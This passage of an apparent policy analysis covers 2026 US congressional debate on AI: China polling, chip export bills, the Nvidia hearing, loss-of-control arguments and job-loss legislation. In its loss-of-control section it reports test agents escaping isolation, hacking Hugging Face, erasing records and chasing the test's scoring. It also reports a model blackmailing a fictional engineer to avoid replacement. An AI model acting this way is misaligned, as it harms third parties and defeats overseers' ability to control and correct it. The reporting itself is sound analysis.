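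Both questions were also worded as if rules meant giving something up. Someone who agreed with Clark that safety makes AI easier to sell could choose stricter rules without believing that the country would lose anything. Most people in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but they picked safety when the pollster made them choose.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports weaker evidence on the trade-off. In the survey, guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members fear that AI will take their work, commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result. Respondents could also support both guardrails and American leadership, so the ranking does not show which they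 would give up if they had to choose.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center, which had no policy to promote, asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, said it was extremely or very important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). The question didn't mention China or any trade-offs. Only 12 percent of adults thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure, so when advocates talk about protecting America's lead, many listeners don't believe there is one.

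Support for chip controls does not seem to depend on enthusiasm for the AI race. American Compass, a think tank that wants a complete ban on sales of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in May 2026. Respondents read arguments for and against selling chips to China, then arguments about selling only older ones. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), 67 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats wanted to "prohibit the sale of any AI chips to China". Yet only 39 percent of Democrats said winning the AI race was even somewhat important.

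The survey also asked supporters of restrictions for their best reason. Among those who favored a complete ban, 44 percent chose the danger of an authoritarian government having AI, while 17 percent chose the need for the biggest possible lead. American Compass did not break these answers down by party, but they suggest that an advocate can argue for chip controls without telling Democrats that America must win.

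### Experiments with warnings about China

A poll measures what people think, and an experiment can show whether a particular message changes it. For Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
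- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

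On average they weakly agreed with both. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead did not make people more willing to invest. Hawking's article described the same danger as Musk's but did not have the same effect, so advocates can't assume that every warning about war will work. The experiment predates ChatGPT and concerned military AI, which people may see differently from superintelligence.

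Other experiments tested whether a foreign threat brings the parties together. In 2019 the political scientist Rachel Myrick had Americans read a summary of an intelligence assessment of foreign threats. Some read that it came from nonpartisan experts, others from the Trump administration. She found some evidence that naming the administration as the source pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart on policy toward China.

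Researchers repeated the test in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a version that attributed the warning to the Biden administration. The warning said that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidizing its companies. It increased support in both parties for tough policies, including higher military spending and limits on scientific exchange, whichever administration it was attributed to. By then both parties saw China as a threat, which may explain why the source mattered less than it had in 2019.

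Neither experiment found that the warning reduced hostility between the parties. The 2023 study measured hostility in four ways, including how warmly people felt toward the other party and how much they trusted it to do what was right. Fear of China can win support for policies aimed at China, but these findings give no reason to expect it to make a Republican trust a Democrat's bill on American AI companies. Both experiments tested voters, and legislators may behave differently.

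### The objection that industry promoted the race

Some critics think advocates of AI safety should avoid the China argument. Transformer reports that technology companies have used it for years to win contracts and resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovations such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

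OpenAI used the national security argument to seek government help as well as to resist rules. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

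Another objection is that if every delay helps China, any safety test that takes time looks like a concession, whatever danger it might reveal. Talk of a race also makes an agreement between the US and China harder to reach. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration released its plan, which opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

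Transformer also questions whether China is racing toward AGI. The government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu, which wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

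Transformer accepts that some people who promote the race story have legitimate concerns, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. Published plans are also limited evidence, because governments don't announce everything they plan to do. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and Beijing's priorities could change.

A government with no AGI program of its own could still steal the weights of an American model and use the model for cyberattacks. Doubts that China is racing to build AGI therefore weaken the case for deregulation more than the case for guarding laboratories. They may also help the case for a treaty, since a government that isn't racing to build superintelligence would give up less by agreeing not to build it.

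Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded more than one side of the debate. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder. The foundation also funded two research organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China.

### Chip controls as a request both parties can support

Agreement about China has built bipartisan support for export controls. In November 2026 legislators from both parties asked to include three measures in the annual defense authorization bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster cosponsor in the House, would crack down on smuggling. The Match Act, which Republican Senator Pete Ricketts sponsors, would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking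 equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren cosponsor in the Senate, would give Congress more oversight of chip exports.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales, and Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress might not be able to stop a sale even after being notified.

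A similar measure had failed a year earlier. Banks had championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and that negotiators removed it from the 2025 defense bill. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met privately with Trump and the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025.

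Exactly one year later, Huang testified publicly before the same committee. That morning the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to include the three new bills in the defense package. He was the last congressional leader whose approval the bills needed, according to people who spoke to Eastland anonymously. Both chambers still had to pass the package. The White House had suggested changes to two of the bills but, as of November, had not endorsed them.

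The change came after reports that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had been one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Chip controls already had the support of a bipartisan majority, as the January committee vote shows, but that had not been enough to overcome opposition from Nvidia and the White House.

### The Nvidia hearing

Scott opened the hearing on 3 December 2026 by saying that the country was in a global race it must not lose. He then asked about Nvidia, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), "Can supposedly American companies be entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight?" He was talking about chips, but the question could equally apply to a company building superintelligence.

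Huang accepted part of the charge, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and said it was strengthening its safeguards. He also said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

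In YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk and of lying about chips going to China, which he denied. She also accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports instead of enforcing the law. She then argued for regulation more broadly, saying that Huang, like many heads of technology companies, might go on opposing "meaningful regulations", but that his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws.

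Warren began with a claim that few senators would dispute, that the Chinese military should not have American AI chips. She then blamed a company for putting profit first, much as Scott had, and argued from this that such companies could not regulate themselves. She said that she wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but she recognized that some senators might disagree and invited them to oppose chip sales "no matter your view of AI regulation generally".

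In a CNBC interview before the hearing, she had gone further, saying that a giant company that behaves as if it is above the law is "too big, too powerful" and that the government should apply antitrust law, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big and Too Powerful'* (2026). Her complaint there was about corporate power, with smuggled chips as only one example. The remedy also differed, since breaking up Nvidia could reduce its political influence but would not by itself keep chips out of China or make any AI system safer.

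Republicans on the committee also attacked Nvidia's conduct. Ricketts wanted to subpoena members of its board. Eastland reported that Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill". Banks criticized corporate power almost as directly as Warren did, but his bill would have controlled who could buy chips, not what American companies could build with them.

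## The argument that humans could lose control of AI

Chip controls offer no protection if the company that builds an advanced AI system loses control of it. Advocates who want Congress to address that danger usually make an argument with four steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend, or how to check which goals it has.
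3. A system with the wrong goals may resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
4. If it succeeds, people may not get a second chance.

In April 2026, Bernie Sanders hosted a panel at the Capitol where American and Chinese researchers presented much of this argument. Sanders compared the industry to "a runaway train with no brakes". Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the audience that companies were openly trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and suggested a trip to the Washington zoo to see whether the smartest species was in the cages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

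Advocates conclude that the government should slow or stop this work until someone can show that the systems will stay under control. A legislator who doubts any step in the argument can reject that conclusion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in 2026 gave advocates a real case to cite. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.) OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to erase the records of their actions, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

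Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

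People still disagree about what the incident shows. METR concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers, which is consistent with both sides' accounts. To someone who accepts the loss-of-control argument, the incident looks like a small example of losing control, because the agents pursued a narrow objective by means that no person had approved. A skeptic can reply that OpenAI built agents to hack and secured them badly, and that they then hacked the wrong target.

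OpenAI could still act against the agents once it had identified them. But it didn't identify them until a week after the attack ended, and people can't restrain a system if they don't know what it is doing.

Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had been "reckless" in running the test and in reportedly failing to put protections in place after discovering the attack, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

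### Where people dispute the argument

Few people deny that companies want to build systems more capable than humans, but there is disagreement about whether they will succeed soon. Several of Trump's officials doubt it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, said in September that forecasts for superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in "only a few years". He also said that AI was already "designing better AI", which is known as recursive self-improvement.

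The phrase "AI is designing better AI" can describe a tool that helps human researchers or a system that does the research without them. A legislator who hears it should ask the witness how much of the work people still do. After the November election, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, forecast that companies might fully automate AI research as early as 2027, citing a new METR report among other evidence.

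The claim that nobody can reliably set or check an AI system's goals follows from how companies make AI. Developers train a model on examples, reward the behavior they want, and test the result, rather than writing its goals into it as instructions. A model that passes the tests may have learned what its developers intended or only how to pass. Wiblin fears that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be able to hide them.

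Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher on the April panel, explained the danger differently. He thought today's systems already posed catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the technology understands. His institute had identified 94 classes of safety threat, and he traced every one to human behavior reflected in the training data. If misplaced trust is the main problem, limits on where people use AI could help more than limits on how capable companies make it. Mike Johnson and Thom Tillis favor self-regulation, so they are in effect trusting the companies to solve the problem of goals as well.

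A capable AI system could have a reason to resist being switched off even if it didn't fear death, because almost any goal becomes harder to achieve after a shutdown. At an event with Sanders in November 2025, Hinton said an AI much more persuasive than people could talk the person at the switch out of using it, according to The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems may resist being shut down or replaced, but it is limited. In Anthropic's test, Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, and the company had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Nobody designed such a choice in the Hugging Face attack, but hiding the records of a break-in falls short of preventing a shutdown.

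Members of both parties have responded to this fear with bills that would require a kill switch. If Hinton is right about persuasion, the switch could fail when people most needed it. A kill switch is a better answer to agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, which are disobedient but much less capable than the systems he has in mind. A careful staff member will probably notice this problem if an advocate uses Hinton's argument to support a kill switch.

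No experiment can prove in advance that an error would be irreversible. People have been able to respond to every incident that companies have disclosed so far. Some take this as evidence that companies can learn from their mistakes, while others think it has been luck that won't last as systems improve. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, once expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe. In September he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Because he changed his mind, his warning should count for more than one from someone who was always pessimistic, but it is still a judgment about systems that nobody has built.

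### Comparing warnings, tests and incidents

Only expert warnings support the whole argument, because nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The probabilities experts give are opinions, since they have no past cases to calculate them from. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, while Tegmark thought the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI was probably much higher than 20 percent. These estimates are also for different outcomes. A member of Congress who hears both may conclude, with some justification, that nobody knows the risk.

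In a laboratory test, researchers can repeat a situation, change one detail at a time and catch bad behavior before it hurts anybody. But because they choose the situation, a critic can always say that they designed it to produce bad behavior. A test can still affect a legislator, as the blackmail test affected Neal Dunn at the June 2025 hearing.

Real incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, because there is a victim and the company has to explain itself. However, they involve today's systems, and the company holds most of the records. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal claimed no more than this evidence supports in a September letter to congressional leaders, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that the attacks had removed doubts about the ability of AI agents "to wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure" and that "Industry-led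 evaluations are not enough." The incidents support both statements without any claim about extinction. An advocate who argues that AI could end humanity has to rely on expert judgment as well, and should tell the member of Congress so.

### Candor or salesmanship

Dario Amodei's warning that AI could go very badly could both hurt and help his company. It can sound candid because it invites regulation and could frighten customers, which a chief executive would seem to have little reason to risk unless he believed what he was saying. But it also suggests to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and it can give him a large part in writing the rules.

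Several Republicans suspected that the warnings of September 2026 served AI companies' commercial interests. Ted Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to "lock us into market dominance", according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Rent-seeking means using government to gain income a company could not win in open competition. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell later.

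Unlike Cruz, who feared that regulation would protect the largest companies, Trump worried that it would ruin them. In a social media post on 14 September, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule is unlikely to do both, so legislators have to look at who must comply and how much compliance costs. An expensive license for every developer could keep small competitors out. The bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would apply its safety duties to large frontier developers, so it is harder to describe as a way for them to exclude startups.

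Scott also told Raw Story that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. The usual reply is that if one company stops alone, its competitors will continue the work, so only a rule for everybody would help. OpenAI took this position on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would lobby for mandatory national safety requirements and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to LaCasse. The offer is less persuasive because OpenAI had already used the race with China to seek public money.

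A speaker's motive affects whether people listen to a warning, even though it doesn't determine whether the warning is true. Advocates therefore have good reason to look for witnesses with no financial stake in the issue.

### Jacob Coxon and the Hinton briefing

Jacob Coxon, one such witness, had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he quit after four months and gave up his equity. On 8 September he posted that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that AI developers held this belief. Coxon also said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly (Mediafax, *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*).

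Amrith Ramkumar, who covers technology for The Wall Street Journal, said in a PBS interview carried by TPT that this warning had reached more people than others because Coxon was leaving the industry and "no longer has skin in the game". Coxon's colleagues could check one claim in his post because it was about what they believed. Their replies are strong evidence that some developers are sincere, which partly answers the charge of salesmanship, but they could still be wrong about extinction.

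On 16 September Hinton and other specialists briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at Sanders's invitation. The planned speakers included Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), relying on NBC News, reported that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who attended. The meeting was not a formal hearing, so nobody testified under oath and there was no transcript. The public knows about it from what people told reporters afterwards.

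Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, and called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". Elizabeth Warren thought only minutes remained to gain real control over AI agents. Sanders saw a growing sense of urgency among members, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*.

A few hours later Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can stop by objecting. The bill would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the bill without a vote. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill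 switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

### Changes in talk and changes in position

Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action in the days after Coxon's post. By 18 September more than a dozen Republicans had told the news outlet MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, although Trump had dismissed those risks, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Such statements do not commit members to anything, and a change of position would mean backing a remedy they had not backed before or accepting political damage for it.

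| Member | What the member said | What the member did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz (R) | Called the risk catastrophic, but accused large companies of rent-seeking | Worked on a bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Mediafax, Raw Story, Roll Call |
| Josh Hawley (R) | Said Congress could not delay much longer | Asked for a vote on his existing bill with Blumenthal and announced an inquiry into OpenAI | Solender, LaCasse |
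| Ted Lieu (D) | Said people should control AI, not the reverse | Promoted a kill-switch bill that had been in committee since July | Cumhuriyet, HuffPost Greece |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Wrote that "we need AI to flourish" | Sponsored the kill-switch bill with Lieu and called for prudent policymaking | Solender |
| Lori Trahan (D) | Said Congress should get off the sidelines | Promoted her existing bill with Obernolte | Mediafax, Solender |

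Hawley, Lieu, Moran and Trahan had all backed their bills before Coxon resigned, so they became more vocal in September but still wanted the same things. Lieu had changed his position earlier. He had once asked for a specific harm before legislating, but by July 2026 he was sponsoring a mandate.

The bill from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar is harder to classify. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it, but aides told Roll Call that it built on legislation Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. The resignation may have given an older project new urgency. Five days after the Semafor report, the senators still had not released its text.

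Kennedy took the clearest political risk of any Republican by asking for a mandate that his own party's senators didn't want. Hinton probably didn't persuade him to do it, because the day before the briefing Kennedy was already defending the bill and predicting that it would fail (RedState, *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, 2026). He told Fox News afterwards that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to regulate (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

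Trump and Johnson did not change their positions. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal that was ready for a vote. Budd wanted companies to put more engineering effort into safety without slowing down, "because China's not slowing down". Some Democrats were also unpersuaded. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who would not be named, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them.

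### How the argument goes in a meeting

The argument's main strength is that it addresses the danger advocates care about most. A member of Congress persuaded by it has no reason to think that beating China or taxing AI companies would be enough. The argument also isn't clearly aligned with either party. Kennedy and Sanders could attend the same briefing, and the skeptics included Paul and an unnamed Democrat.

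That could change quickly. Thune complained that Democrats "clearly are trying to politicize this". Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans "should be ashamed" of doing nothing. Republicans who agree with Hinton but hear his argument mostly from Democrats get the message that acting on it would go against their party, so advocates need people like Kennedy to make the case to other Republicans.

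In a meeting, the first difficulty is often that the argument sounds like science fiction. Kennedy embraced the comparison when he said that AI could "turn into an independent species", like the Terminator. That image is memorable, but RedState found it easy to mock. In December 2025 Sanders could only reply that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept" as people had thought, according to The Washington Times (2025). Lieu had a better answer after the Hinton briefing, when he agreed that the story was crazy and straight out of science fiction but pointed out that it had just happened. This works as long as "it" means agents that ignored their operators' limits. If a member of Congress thinks Lieu means a machine takeover, they will infer more than the Hugging Face attack can support.

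The argument also gives members of Congress nothing to show voters, because a law that prevents a catastrophe produces no factory, clinic or tax cut, and voters may never know that it worked. The burdens of such a law are easier to picture. Paul asked on the Senate floor, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Advocates can answer him by limiting a bill to the most capable models and stating which products it does not cover, but they still compete with issues that voters notice every month. In the last days before the election recess, Johnson planned to bring a bill on data centers to the House floor but showed no sign of planning a wider AI bill.

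Some advocates answer that voters do care. Bill Foster said that AI was often the top issue people raised with him at home. But those people may have been worried about jobs, chatbots or electricity bills rather than losing control of AI. Before-and-after dial tests with voters can examine that distinction. Hawley and Blumenthal took a more practical approach by writing about public websites and infrastructure, which people in every state depend on.

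A member can also accept the whole argument and still not know what to do next. "We need to slow down," Hinton told reporters, but that is not a proposal a senator can vote on. The proposals made in September offered too many possible next steps. Semafor reported that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certification of new models, liability, criminal penalties and a new federal agency. Others wanted a kill switch, a select committee, a pause or a ban on superintelligence. A busy member may choose whatever takes the least effort. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still liked the idea of a select committee, because it could "do that work for me".

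Wiblin suggests steps Congress could take despite Trump's veto, such as requiring companies to secure their model weights, which he thinks members of both parties would support. He considers whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports less certain to pass. He admits these measures would not be enough, because he thinks safety requires slowing the whole race. He doesn't believe two-thirds of Congress would vote for that.

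This leaves advocates with an awkward choice. If they warn of extinction and then ask for incident reports, the warning can seem insincere. If they ask for a ban, they may lose a member of Congress who would have voted for testing. They can reduce the problem by explaining what Congress would learn from a small step. Wiblin, for example, lists questions for company staff to answer under oath about what models the companies are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have kept embarrassing safety tests secret. Hawley sought answers without waiting for a new law. He sent Altman a letter with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer them.

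## The argument about jobs and concentrated economic power

Even if a company could keep a superintelligence under control, the company would still own it. The economic argument is about what that ownership would do to everyone else, and it has four steps:

1. AI systems do work that employers now pay people to do.
2. Income that workers would have earned as wages goes to the people who own the AI systems and the businesses that use them.
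3. Few people own most of these companies, so the income gathers in few hands.
4. The owners use their wealth to gain political influence, and the country comes to depend on what they own.

The labor share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers. An imaginary town shows how it can fall while the economy grows. Ten people own all the town's companies, 90 people work for them, and AI raises the town's yearly income from $10 million to $15 million. These numbers are not a forecast.

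| | Before AI | AI replaces many workers | AI mostly helps workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $10 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Wages | $6 million | $4.5 million | $6.6 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Average per worker, including those who lose their jobs | $66,700 | $50,000 | $73,300 |
| Average per owner | $400,000 | $1,050,000 | $840,000 |

In this example, if AI replaces many workers, the average worker loses a quarter of their income while the average owner's income more than doubles. If AI mostly helps workers, they earn 10 percent more, but the labor share still falls. A falling labor share doesn't prove that workers are poorer, and owners can pull further ahead without anybody losing a job. The example exaggerates the third step, because many American workers own some shares through retirement accounts.

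The fourth step has two parts, money and dependence. Money pays for lobbying and campaigns, and Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Employers depend on workers' labor and bargain partly to avoid strikes, but a strike puts little pressure on them if AI can do the strikers' jobs. A government that depended on a few AI companies for tax revenue, military systems and a rising stock market would also find it hard to regulate them.

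### Job loss, monopoly and domination

Advocates often merge three claims: that AI will take people's jobs, that a few companies will control the market for AI, and that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else. Any of these could be true without the others.

Mass unemployment, monopoly and domination are separate risks. If dozens of companies sold AI cheaply, millions of people could lose their jobs without any company having a monopoly, and customers would get much of the gain through lower prices. A monopoly could overcharge every hospital and school for an AI tool without putting their staff out of work, because the staff would still be needed to operate it. A president or chief executive could dominate others without mass unemployment or a monopoly by replacing officials, police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems that never do.

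Addressing each claim also requires a different law. Unemployment benefits help people who lose their jobs but do not weaken a monopoly, and breaking up a monopoly does not stop a government from using AI against its citizens.

The claim about domination is the most closely connected to superintelligence, and it gets stronger if engineers solve the problem of control. An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would reassure people who fear that nobody could switch it off, but alarm people who distrust the owner. Bernie Sanders put this concern first in a caption to a November 2025 video, which NOTUS quoted. He denied that AI is inherently bad and wrote, "The question is: WHO controls it & for what purpose?"

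### How the left and the right tell it

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, describe a conflict between billionaires and workers. Announcing a bill in March 2026, Sanders objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy, democracy and the future of humanity, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026). That sentence covers all three claims. At their press conference, Ocasio-Cortez concentrated on jobs. She said AI had caused more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year, and added, "These are communities. These are families" (Engadget, *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*). Elizabeth Warren's complaint that Nvidia had become too big and too powerful was closer to the claim about monopoly.

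Josh Hawley also frames the issue as ordinary people against technology companies, but he talks more about what the companies do to families than about how rich their owners are. He wants to ensure "that AI works for the people, not the other way around" (*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025). When a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, Hawley concluded that "no amount of profit justifies destroying a child's life" and wanted Congress to respond by banning AI chatbots for minors (Axios, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*). Ted Cruz, who generally opposes regulation, offers a third version of the argument when he accuses AI companies of wanting the government to protect their market dominance.

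These politicians blame the same small group of companies and executives, which helps explain why Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared at the same assembly in September 2026. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has supporters on the left and right, also has clauses against monopoly. But the left usually proposes taxes on AI profits, stronger unions and public ownership, while the right is more likely to favor antitrust cases, lawsuits and bans on particular products.

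Support tends to narrow when a bill proposes a remedy that costs money. In October 2026 Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would extend unemployment benefits from the current standard of up to 26 weeks to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) names Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Warren as cosponsors, all Democrats. Hawley could have agreed with Wyden about workers' fears and still opposed paying for longer benefits.

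Some remedies draw support from both parties, and a pro-union bill can attract a few Republicans. Warren wants antitrust action too, and Hawley is the Senate champion of the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which aims to speed up union contracts. In early December he demanded a committee vote on it. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, the Republican chair who schedules the committee's votes, resisted, although the bill probably had enough support to pass the committee, according to The National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026).

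### Bills to count the jobs

Members of both parties have agreed more readily on measuring job losses than on compensating people for them. Three Senate bills would collect data on these losses.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (November 2025) | Hawley (R), Mark Warner (D) | Make public companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining every quarter |
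| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (December 2025) | Jim Banks (R), John Hickenlooper (D) | Add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |
| Workforce Transparency Act (April 2026) | Warner (D), Ted Budd (R) | Let AI companies and their large customers volunteer data on how people use AI |

The first bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would require the most of employers. A company would count a layoff if it was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the person's work. The Labor Department would publish the results and decide which private companies also had to report. Reporting would be voluntary under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which would bar federal agencies from treating a company unfavorably for sharing nothing. An advocate who tells a member of Congress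 that tracking AI layoffs has bipartisan support should say which bill, because Budd has put his name only to the voluntary one.

None of the three had advanced far by the autumn. Hawley and Warner's bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. AIP's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* had earlier listed two Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones. In mid-2026, Democrats Steven Horsford of Nevada and Sara Jacobs of California introduced a House version with one Republican, James Moylan of Guam, a territorial delegate who cannot vote on final passage.

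Banks's bill had broader support, and a subcommittee he chairs discussed it at a hearing in July. Two of the bill's three Republican sponsors, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, lost their elections in November. This Congress ends within weeks, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any unpassed bills in January.

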